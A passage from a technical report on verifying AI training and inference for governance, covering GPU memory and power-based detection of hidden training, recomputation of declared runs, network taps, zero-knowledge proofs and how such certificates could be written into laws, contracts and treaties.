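A verifier can test a GPU's memory using existing hardware. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), the verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data that software cannot compress. Then, at an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number, which the GPU must combine with stored data read from scattered locations in the memory. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for other work, the GPU must fetch it over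 the slower PCIe connection, and the answer arrives late.

This shows that the data stayed in place, but it doesn't show what the rest of the GPU was doing. Monfared and colleagues accept that another GPU of the same model could respond in its place, and they describe their measurements as indications of use, not proof. They also tested timed puzzles, which took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and longer still with a larger model. But frequent puzzles use a lot of power and computing time.

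Gloria Z suggests testing for a declared model's weights instead of random data. Suppose the example model runs on pairs of GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Its weights take up 140 of each pair's 160 gigabytes, leaving 20. Training the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 98 gigabytes for its weights and optimizer state, at 14 bytes per parameter. That is far more than one pair has free, but five pairs have 100 gigabytes free between them. Serving users takes some of that space, and training split across five pairs would be slow, so the test makes hidden training harder without ruling it out.

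### Network traffic and total energy

Large training runs send a lot of data between machines. In the example run, each GPU may exchange 35 gigabytes of corrections with its counterparts per update, whereas separate copies of a model that answers questions exchange little data with each other. The training traffic stays inside the building, so *How to Catch a GPU* describes the outside connection as a weak signal that a developer could easily remove.

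Baker and colleagues propose tapping the links between servers. At about 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. The encryption used in confidential computing would also hide the contents of the traffic from the tap, though the verifier could still measure its volume and timing. Even with unencrypted data, nobody has worked out how to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program.

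Power is easier to measure, and the verifier can use its own meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that energy use is a poor guide to the number of operations, because the energy per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending largely on the numbers being multiplied. A cheating developer can choose numbers that make its declared work use less energy, then use the energy saved for hidden work, which may need as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

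Let *u* be the share of the machine's peak capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, has to stay below two limits:

energy limit = *u* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26  
time limit = 2 × (1 − *u*)

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't computing. The 2 is there because hidden 8-bit operations can run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. Both limits are about 1.16 when *u* is 0.42, so in the worst case the meter cannot rule out more hidden work than the machine's full capacity in the declared format. This is a cautious upper bound, but the researchers also built a real schedule that hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity and used no more energy than an honest run.

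The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy that work needs. This requires knowing the clock speed of the developer's chips, which no existing method can reliably provide. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the bound falls to 0.059. Even that may be too loose. If it held for the accelerators in the example run, 5.9% of their peak capacity over 11 days would be about 9 × 10²³ operations, nearly three times what the 7-billion-parameter model needs.

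### Recognising training by its power pattern

A power meter is more useful for showing what kind of work took place. Training alternates between bursts of arithmetic and pauses for communication, often about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this and found that a meter taking two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second, could detect at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

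Developers could hide the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each update. The most effective disguise escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a small test on real training, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same quality. All the power data came from a simulation, though, and hidden training always made up at least a fifth of the simulated AI load. Nobody has shown that the method would detect training that used 1% of a site.

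Measuring each GPU separately avoids diluting the signal. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around an H200's power cables and trained a classifier to tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from work unrelated to AI. It was right 97% of the time on models missing from its training data. Some disguises were harder to detect, particularly those also missing from that data.

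In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that learned the patterns of permitted work and flagged everything else, rather than learning what forbidden work looks like. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The permitted work was a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and the GPU idling.

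The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of each, such as how its fluctuations were spread across frequencies. It learned from one set of permitted recordings and used another to set the threshold for calling a window unusual. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were unusual.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, although it was built without any examples of it. Some of this training was disguised in one of five ways: by alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the timing of updates, padding them, or limiting the GPU's power. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, among periods of inference. The detector caught them all, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the rest,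 the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The detector's weak point is the reference recording. If the inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, the mistake is usually obvious. When idle time was left out, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle. But if the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can fail silently. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The detector then missed all the training in the disguise that most resembled inference, with no extra alarms to reveal this. It still caught undisguised training, so it would have seemed to work in a simple test.

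A workload certificate cannot solve this problem by itself. It could show that the approved program ran during the reference recording, but a second virtual machine might have been training a model at the same time, which is what the detector is meant to find. Inspectors would have to control the machine during the recording and make recordings on several days, because a detector using a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. Later, they should test the detector on both disguised and undisguised training.

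### From one GPU to a data centre

Kimpson's experiment used a model with 168 million parameters on a single GPU, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. A commercial site serves many models to a changing mix of users, and each kind of permitted work would have to be in the reference. Kimpson did not test how well the detector works as the reference grows. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The alarm was also on 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI.

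False alarms could be the biggest obstacle at scale. At one per GPU every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have about 1,100 an hour. The rate for a busy site is uncertain, because the tested GPU was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. The test day included less than half an hour of permitted text generation. This produced no false alarms, but with so little data, the true rate during text generation could be as high as six per GPU per hour.

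The verifier could respond only to alarms that last longer, at the risk of missing short bursts of training. It could also look for groups of GPUs that raise alarms together, since a large hidden run needs many chips at once. Kimpson tested neither idea on a cluster. Inspectors could not investigate every alarm at such a site, but they could use the alarms to decide which machines to visit and which declared jobs to re-run.

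## Checking a run without trusting the accelerator

Recomputation, or re-running a declared job, is also the most direct way to check a certificate when the hardware is in doubt. The verifier loads a checkpoint from the developer's records, trains it on the data listed next, and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint. The verifier can use its own machines, so the check works even if someone has stolen a signing key from the developer's data centre. But the verifier has to see the data and the weights, which many developers will refuse to show. Rival states could get around this with network taps and jointly guarded computers. A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a computation without seeing its secret parts or repeating it.

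### From proof-of-learning to training transcripts

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in 2021, in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. The verifier re-runs the intervals in which the weights changed most, and accepts an interval if the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. The scheme doesn't require an exact match because repeated runs diverge. Jia and colleagues expected forging a record to take at least as much work as real training.

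Forgery turned out to take much less computation. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues started from a finished model, invented earlier checkpoints, and slightly altered the training images until one update led from each invented checkpoint to roughly the next. A year later, Congyu Fang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original scheme, found attacks that took even less. One hid the false step among small updates that the verifier would not re-run. Another used updates so tiny that almost any result fell within the verifier's tolerance. Fang's group concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

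These attacks worked because the developer could choose its data after training, predict which intervals the verifier would pick, or submit false results that fell within the tolerance. A stronger scheme fixes the dataset and its order before training, picks the intervals at random afterwards, and makes the re-runs reproduce the original results exactly.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adds evidence from the chips. Each accelerator would occasionally hash the weights in its memory and store the result. Inspectors would later collect these hashes from a sample of chips. The developer would have to explain each hash with a training transcript, a record of the data, code, settings and checkpoints that led to those weights. A developer could no longer invent a whole history after the run, because it would have to match hashes the chips had already stored. The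 chain of signed segments described earlier for certified runs is also a transcript of this kind, but it relies more on the hardware.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023), describes a test of the data that requires less computation. A model does slightly better on records it has just trained on than on similar records it hasn't, and the advantage fades as training continues. The verifier measures each checkpoint's error on the data that the developer claims to have used just before it. If the error doesn't dip as expected, the developer probably trained on something else. Their tests caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

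This test requires only predictions, not training. If the example run has 10,000 segments and the verifier tests 1,000 claimed records and 1,000 comparison records from each, the test takes about 0.2% as much computation as the run, so the verifier can feasibly cover every segment. The test is much weaker at detecting added data, because a developer who used everything it declared plus a small undeclared archive would still produce all the expected dips.

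### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers store the numbers in a model with a limited number of significant digits and round after each step, so the order of addition affects the result. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. But if the computer adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. Accelerators usually add in a more precise format, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

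An accelerator splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, which can finish in a different order on each run. The split also depends on the chip model, the software version and the number of requests in a batch. In training, each update starts from the previous one's result, so a difference in the last digit can grow until two honest runs have visibly different weights.

Developers can prevent this by fixing the order of every sum. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. At that rate, the example run would take four to 22 hours longer. Most of the delay came from working out the corrections for the model's attention layers, which took 23% to 82% longer depending on the length of the text.

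The overhead is higher if developers split individual layers across several GPUs, as they often do with large models. The GPUs then have to add up partial results within every layer, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the available settings for adding them in a fixed order reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose special software for these sums, but nobody has built it yet.

Inference can also vary between runs. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. When they made each calculation independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, reported an average slowdown of 34%.

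A provider could avoid much of this slowdown by recording how it batched the requests, so that a re-run can add the numbers in the same order. The verifier can use different hardware from the provider's if the verifier's software can follow that order.

### How many segments to re-run

Once re-runs are exact, a verifier can check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the chance that *n* random re-runs find at least one is about

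1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose the example run has 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false. If the verifier re-runs 300 segments, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false segment and so catching the developer. The re-runs take 3% of the run's computing, or about 131,000 chip-hours.

Each segment covers about 89 updates, which took the whole cluster a minute and a half. The verifier can use a smaller cluster. With 1,024 accelerators of the same speed, it could re-run each segment in about 26 minutes and all 300 in just over five days. The developer has to store more, because 10,000 checkpoints of 980 gigabytes each take up 9.8 petabytes. It could keep only every tenth checkpoint along with the hashes of the others, but the verifier might then have to repeat up to ten segments to check one.

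The sample size that the verifier needs depends on how much of the record is false:

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance of detection with 300 re-runs (3% of the computing) | Chance of detection with 3,000 re-runs (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 1 | 3% | 30% |

A developer that trained on an entirely different dataset from the one it declared would fail the first re-run, unless it had also produced a genuine run on the declared data. In that case it could train honestly for 9,999 segments and switch to another model's weights in the remaining one, and 300 re-runs would probably miss that segment.

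The verifier can look for such jumps in every segment by measuring how far the weights moved, which takes very little compute. A switch to an unrelated model would stand out. The developer could make each step look normal by spreading the change over several hundred segments, but random re-runs would then probably include one of those segments. Measuring every segment and re-running a few therefore works better than doing either alone.

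Neither is likely to catch a single segment with a modest amount of undeclared text. One segment of the example run contains about 1.5 billion tokens, so a small archive would easily fit. To guard against this, the verifier has to rely on the certificate or repeat almost the entire run.

Recomputation could make the rejected certificate from the earlier example acceptable, despite the processors' outdated firmware and the unhashed configuration file that the program read. The regulator could re-run 300 segments with its own copy of the program and the file's default settings. If every result matched exactly, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the segments were false. It would also have good evidence that the file had not changed the training.

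If two parties each carry out the whole run, a referee can settle a dispute between them by repeating a single update. The parties compare hashes at the midpoint, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For the example run's 894,000 updates, about 20 comparisons find the first update where their results differ. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that this works if at least one of the parties is honest. In 2024, Megha Srivastava and colleagues made such comparisons work across different types of NVIDIA GPU by training at higher precision and recording how one party rounded its results. They tested this on models of up to 117 million parameters. However, paying someone to repeat all the training is likely to be too expensive for a large run.

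### Network taps and cross-checked recomputation

Two rival states would not let each other copy weights and training data for a re-run. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, describes a design in which each side relies only on its own electronics. The state that owns the data centre is the prover and the other is the verifier.

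1. An optical splitter, which contains no electronics, copies the light in every fibre that connects a group of machines to the outside. The verifier's tap receives the copy.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover stores the traffic itself.
3. Another splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover computes the same hashes and checks that nothing else is leaving.
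4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover brings the matching traffic to a guarded facility on its own site, where both sides have computers.
5. Each side's computers repeat the declared work. They compare the results with each other and with the recorded traffic, and only an answer in an agreed form, such as pass or fail, leaves the room.

The tap could still leak secrets through the timing or colour of its light. The prover therefore receives the signal electronically and resends it as new light at times it chooses. The verifier gets a copy of the new signal to check that the prover hasn't changed the hashes. Either side can take the optical parts to a laboratory at short notice.

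Neither side can fully inspect the accelerators that repeat the work, so Cankaya would keep the recorded answer away from them. A small, simple device would send the accelerator the inputs, then compare the result it returns with the recorded answer. Because a compromised accelerator has no access to that answer, it can't fake a match without doing the calculation.

The design also limits what a prover can gain from secret work, because the results have to leave the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) measures this limit in bits. The better a permitted computation predicts each outgoing token, the less hidden information that token can carry.

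Suppose a service sends out a billion tokens a day, chosen from a vocabulary of about 128,000. With no checks, each token could carry 17 bits of hidden data, enough to smuggle out the 140-gigabyte example model in 66 days. If a re-run gives each observed token a probability of 99%, only about 0.015 bits per token remain unexplained, and smuggling out the model would take more than 200 years. The service must record its random seeds, because a re-run can't otherwise predict tokens chosen at random.

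Network taps are cheap on a data centre's external connections, because little traffic passes there. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates their upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's. For inference, the monitored group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators. Training is harder to monitor, because the verifier has to put the whole cluster inside one boundary or sample the much faster links within it.

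If a state also wants workload certificates from the same cluster, the tap can hash the encrypted traffic between protected machines. For the verifier to check that traffic later, the prover has to keep the encryption keys or a record of exactly how it encrypted each message. The tap's records give the verifier evidence that doesn't depend on a chip's signing key. A prover with a stolen signing key could sign a false training history, but that history would also have to match the traffic the tap had already hashed.

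Much of this has not been built yet. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, repeats Cankaya's caution that the design is a proposal and that many pieces need extensive work. Amodo Design, an engineering firm prototyping the approach, graded the 17 pieces of engineering that the approach needs and rated only four as active. Most of the others had not started or were not on track.

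Cankaya also assumes that the verifier already knows about every data centre, and leaves open how the two sides would tell cheating from a malfunction. A mismatched hash could come from a forged record, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The states would need to agree in advance how to respond to a mismatch, and a prover might exploit a procedure that forgives too many errors.

### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

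A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a run without repeating it. For an output certificate, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then proves that the committed weights produce a given output from a given input. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights and needs no accelerator. The provider can compute the proof on any hardware, because a false proof will fail verification whatever hardware produced it.

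Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum of products. A technique called sumcheck lets a prover convince someone of such a sum without having them add it up. Suppose the prover claims that the four numbers 2, 3, 1 and 6 add up to 12. It treats them as the values of a formula at the four corners of a square, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1:

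f(x, y) = 2 − x + y + 4xy

1. The prover adds the two values for each *x* and sends the result as a formula, g(x) = 5 + 2x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 7 = 12.
2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 4, for which g gives 13. The prover sends h(y) = −2 + 17y, which should equal f(4, y). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −2 + 15 = 13.
3. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 3, for which h gives 49. It then asks the prover to reveal f(4, 3) from its commitment, and checks that this is also 49.

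If the prover had claimed a total of 13, it would have needed a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a random *x* would almost certainly expose the difference. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, and the system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws its random values from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In practice, the prover gets the random values by hashing its earlier messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later without taking part.

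A model also uses functions such as exponentials, for which sums are not enough. For these functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in a table the verifier already knows.

Xia and colleagues explain why proving is so slow. Accelerators are fast at multiplying 8- or 16-bit numbers, but proofs use exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, and together these take up far more space than the model. To prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, a prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It can run on one 80-gigabyte GPU only by handling the layers one at a time. The prover then has to commit to all those values by hashing them or doing elliptic-curve arithmetic on them.

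Rounding causes a further problem because a proof needs a precisely defined calculation. Developers usually convert the model to whole numbers first and prove what the converted model does. Solberg did this with Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the original and converted versions had the same most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard knowledge and mathematics tests after conversion. The proof applies to a provider's answers only if the provider serves the converted model, and the provider needs another certificate to connect that model to the original weights.

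### Proofs for single answers

Proofs of inference improved quickly in 2026. *zkLLM*, published in 2024, needed about 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Solberg's system takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove the same for 4,096 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model. That is 41 to 50 times as long as the serving software in Solberg's paper takes to compute those tokens. The proof covers the whole reply, including random sampling and the decision to stop, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

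Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that around 20,000 of them would leak the weights. The system therefore suits open models, and perhaps closed models that the auditor is allowed to see.

FlashProve does hide the weights. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and described it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on Llama 4 Maverick, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve used a version compressed to four bits per weight, while the ordinary server used eight.

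On one H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one. The provider spends 39 minutes committing to the weights before the first request, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. The team used the proof assistant Lean to verify that the protocol is sound and hides what it should. This verification doesn't rule out mistakes in the program, and Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

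Solberg notes that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use, and it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

Proving an answer takes around 72 times the normal GPU time, so a provider is unlikely to prove every one. It could prove one in a thousand with about 7% more GPU time, provided that someone else chose which ones after it had committed to its answers. Cankaya calculated that at *zkLLM*'s speed, a hundred GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 can produce about 9,300 proofs a day.

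That comparison overstates FlashProve's ability to catch substitutions, because checking one token can miss them. Two versions of the same model usually choose the same next token. FlashProve's converted model differs from the 16-bit original at between 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If a provider secretly used a cheaper version that matched equally often, each proof would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. A day of clean results from one GPU would then put an upper bound of roughly 0.4% on the share of substituted answers, which is still useful to a customer who wants to know whether a provider routinely swaps models.

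Proofs can therefore back up output certificates when a customer doesn't trust the provider's hardware. The server would sign every answer in its TEE and generate proofs for a random sample of them. Sable and FlashProve commit to data with hashes, so the doubts about elliptic curves that affect the chips' signatures don't apply to those commitments.

### Proofs for training

A developer's proof of an update has to cover the prediction, the corrections and the optimizer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each update of VGG-11, a small image model. For language models, the largest demonstrations cover single steps of LoRA fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as running the step.

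At that rate, proving the whole example run would take the cluster about 30 years. Proving 300 random updates out of 894,000 would still take about a third as much compute as the run. Both estimates are optimistic, because full training changes every weight, while LoRA trains only a small added set.

Liang and colleagues avoid that computation by proving a finished model's test score instead of its training. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test questions, then proves its score on them without revealing the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations for 512 tokens takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. Although they call this a proof of training, it doesn't show which data or procedure produced the weights. It could replace the hardware in an evaluation certificate, with the advantage that the developer can't tune the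 model to the questions.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of full-scale pretraining are possible if they cover only part of the run. Before the run, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, it hashes several intermediate results in every layer, while taps or specially secured network cards record the traffic between machines.

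An auditor later picks an update and some of its results at random. The developer repeats the update on its own GPUs and proves that the selected results follow from the committed inputs. Unlike earlier systems, this one would prove the rounded arithmetic the GPU performed, so the developer could train the model in the usual number format.

Checking only randomly selected numbers makes the proof practical but limits what it can detect. With 4,605 selected numbers, the auditor would almost certainly notice if 1% of the results in a table were wrong. If only one in 10,000 were wrong, the auditor would miss the errors 63% of the time.

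Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Nobody has built the system, and the estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs, which they put at a fraction of a percent of the training budget. They measured exact repetition in the 7-billion-parameter test and have no figures from a complete run. For comparison, they cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that proving training with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

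The proposal lists 13 unsolved problems and estimates that a working prototype will take about three years. It identifies the riskiest step as proving how training computes its corrections for a model with at least a million parameters, which it says nobody has demonstrated. Kaizen appears to have done this for a model above that size using simplified arithmetic, so the missing piece is probably a proof that covers the GPU's own rounding. The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models like Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their parameters for each token.

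The scheme still depends on the taps or network cards, because without an outside record of the traffic, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

The practical options for checking training today are certificates and recomputation, and a verifier who doubts the chip can ask for both. The table compares what each method has achieved so far.

| | TEE certificate | Recomputation | Cryptographic proof |
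|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The chip maker, the firmware, the physical security of the machines and the reviewed program | Its own computers, and commitments that the developer made before the check | The mathematics and the checking software; for the pretraining proposal, also the taps |
| Overhead | 11–24% for confidential training on one host, plus a few percent for certification | 1.6–8.2% for exact repetition in one 7-billion-parameter test, plus 3% to re-run 300 of 10,000 segments | 41–94 times for inference; about 1,000 times for a fine-tuning step; 2–10% estimated for sampled pretraining |
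| Secrecy | The verifier needn't see the data or weights | The verifier sees what it re-runs, unless both sides use a guarded facility | FlashProve hides the weights; Sable gradually reveals them |
| Largest model shown | 8 billion parameters, for certified fine-tuning | 7 billion parameters, for exactly repeatable training | 400 billion parameters for inference; 13 billion for a fine-tuning step |
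| Is training covered? | Yes, in prototypes with one GPU | Yes, for the segments that the verifier re-runs | Single fine-tuning steps only; pretraining is a proposal |

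## Writing certificates into a law, a contract or a treaty

### The drafter's decisions

Certificates, re-runs and proofs are binding only if a law, contract or treaty requires them. Its drafters first have to choose the exact claim to be made. A chip cannot certify that a model was "trained only on licensed data", because a licence is an agreement between people. A workable clause splits this claim in two. The developer certifies that a given program produced the weights with a given hash from a dataset with a given Merkle root. A named company signs a statement that it holds licences for everything in that dataset, so the buyer knows whom to sue if the statement is false. The clause should also require a new certificate for every update, including any fine-tuning or compression.

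The next choice is the verifier. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor will tend to pick a lenient one, so a regulator could approve several auditors and assign them at random. The parties should also agree who pays for the checks before either of them knows the result. Re-running 300 of the example run's 10,000 segments takes 131,000 chip-hours, or about $262,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

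Chips and firmware change faster than laws do, so a statute should not list the accepted hardware itself. It can tell an agency to keep a list of accepted processors, accelerators, firmware versions and signature algorithms, and to judge each certificate by what was publicly known on the day it entered a public log. The rule should also cover who owns the machines, because cheap attacks on memory make a certificate from the developer's own data centre much weaker evidence than one from an independent operator's.

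Secrecy is easiest to settle item by item. The public might see the hash of the weights, the date and the verifier's decision. The regulator might also see the number of operations and the dataset's root, while only an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement reads the code and a sample of records. Two rival states would have to negotiate even what the public sees, since dates and chip counts reveal how fast a programme is moving.

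The text must also specify what happens when a certificate is missing or fails. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and suggest that an AI agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation. A missing certificate should be treated the same way, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would not produce one. Outdated firmware should bring a milder response, such as a deadline for having parts of the run recomputed. Recomputation requires saved checkpoints, so the developer must keep them until the verifier has accepted the certificate.

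The hardest decision is who settles whether a mismatch was a fault or a deception, and by what rule. Suppose accidental hardware errors spoil one segment in 1,000. If a single mismatch counted as cheating, an auditor who re-ran 300 segments would wrongly accuse an honest developer 26% of the time. Requiring three mismatches cuts that to about 0.4%, but a developer who falsified 1% of the segments would then escape 36% of the time. A better rule is that any mismatch triggers a larger sample. In another 1,000 re-runs, the honest developer would have about one mismatch and the dishonest one about eleven. The larger sample takes a tenth of the run's computing, and it still would not settle a dispute over one suspicious segment. To settle such a dispute, the parties need a technical panel, appointed in advance, with access to the cluster's error logs and the staff who ran it.

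### What present rules ask for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a data declaration that a certificate could support. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what goes into it. The provider names the large public datasets it used, describes its other sources in prose and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of text scraped (the top 5% or the top 1,000 for small companies). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. It gives the size of the data only in three very broad ranges, and the provider can keep the exact mix secret.

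The Commission's AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the training-data disclosure template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used particular works. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the office can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of scientists. A provider that breaks the disclosure rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

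The duty to publish summaries of training content began in August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries and found five, none from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

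The Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations relies on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures. The American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations ended in January 2025, when the government revoked the order that set it. Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the Commission also uses 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The example run, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, falls between that figure and the Act's 10²⁵ threshold, so its developer must publish a summary, but the law does not presume that the model poses systemic risk.

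California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Like the European rules, it provides no way to check a summary against the training run.

American proposals on chip security concern the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would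 cost less than $1 million over several years. The check would use the same kind of protected key as a workload certificate, but would show only where the chip is.

None of these measures requires hardware attestation of training data, weights or answers, but a European provider could offer it voluntarily. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain and trained on it. A provider with a certified dataset could prove its answer to the rightsholder.

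### How ready the technology is

In 2026, one researcher published two taxonomies that rate how close such mechanisms are to being used. The April taxonomy covers hardware, and the September one covers inference, the running of finished models.

| Mechanism | Published | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | April | Currently deployable |
| TEE attestation of workloads on accelerators, to a standard fit for regulation | April | Requires research and development |
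| Proof of training from saved checkpoints | April | Requires research and development |
| TEE attestation of inference | September | Near-term, roughly 2–3 years |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | September | Requires research and development, roughly 5–10 years |

The April ratings come from a review of published research, and where sources disagreed, the rating follows the more cautious one. For the September ratings, Ansari also examined product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on 22 May 2026. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was more cautious by one step on the other two. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample is small, and the score falls to 0.53 if a one-step difference counts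 as heavily as a larger one.

Ansari found no vendor offering complete output certificates. Anthropic and Google come closest. They sign parts of a model's reasoning so that their servers can detect changes when a customer sends the text back, but those signatures don't tie the final answer to the input and the weights.

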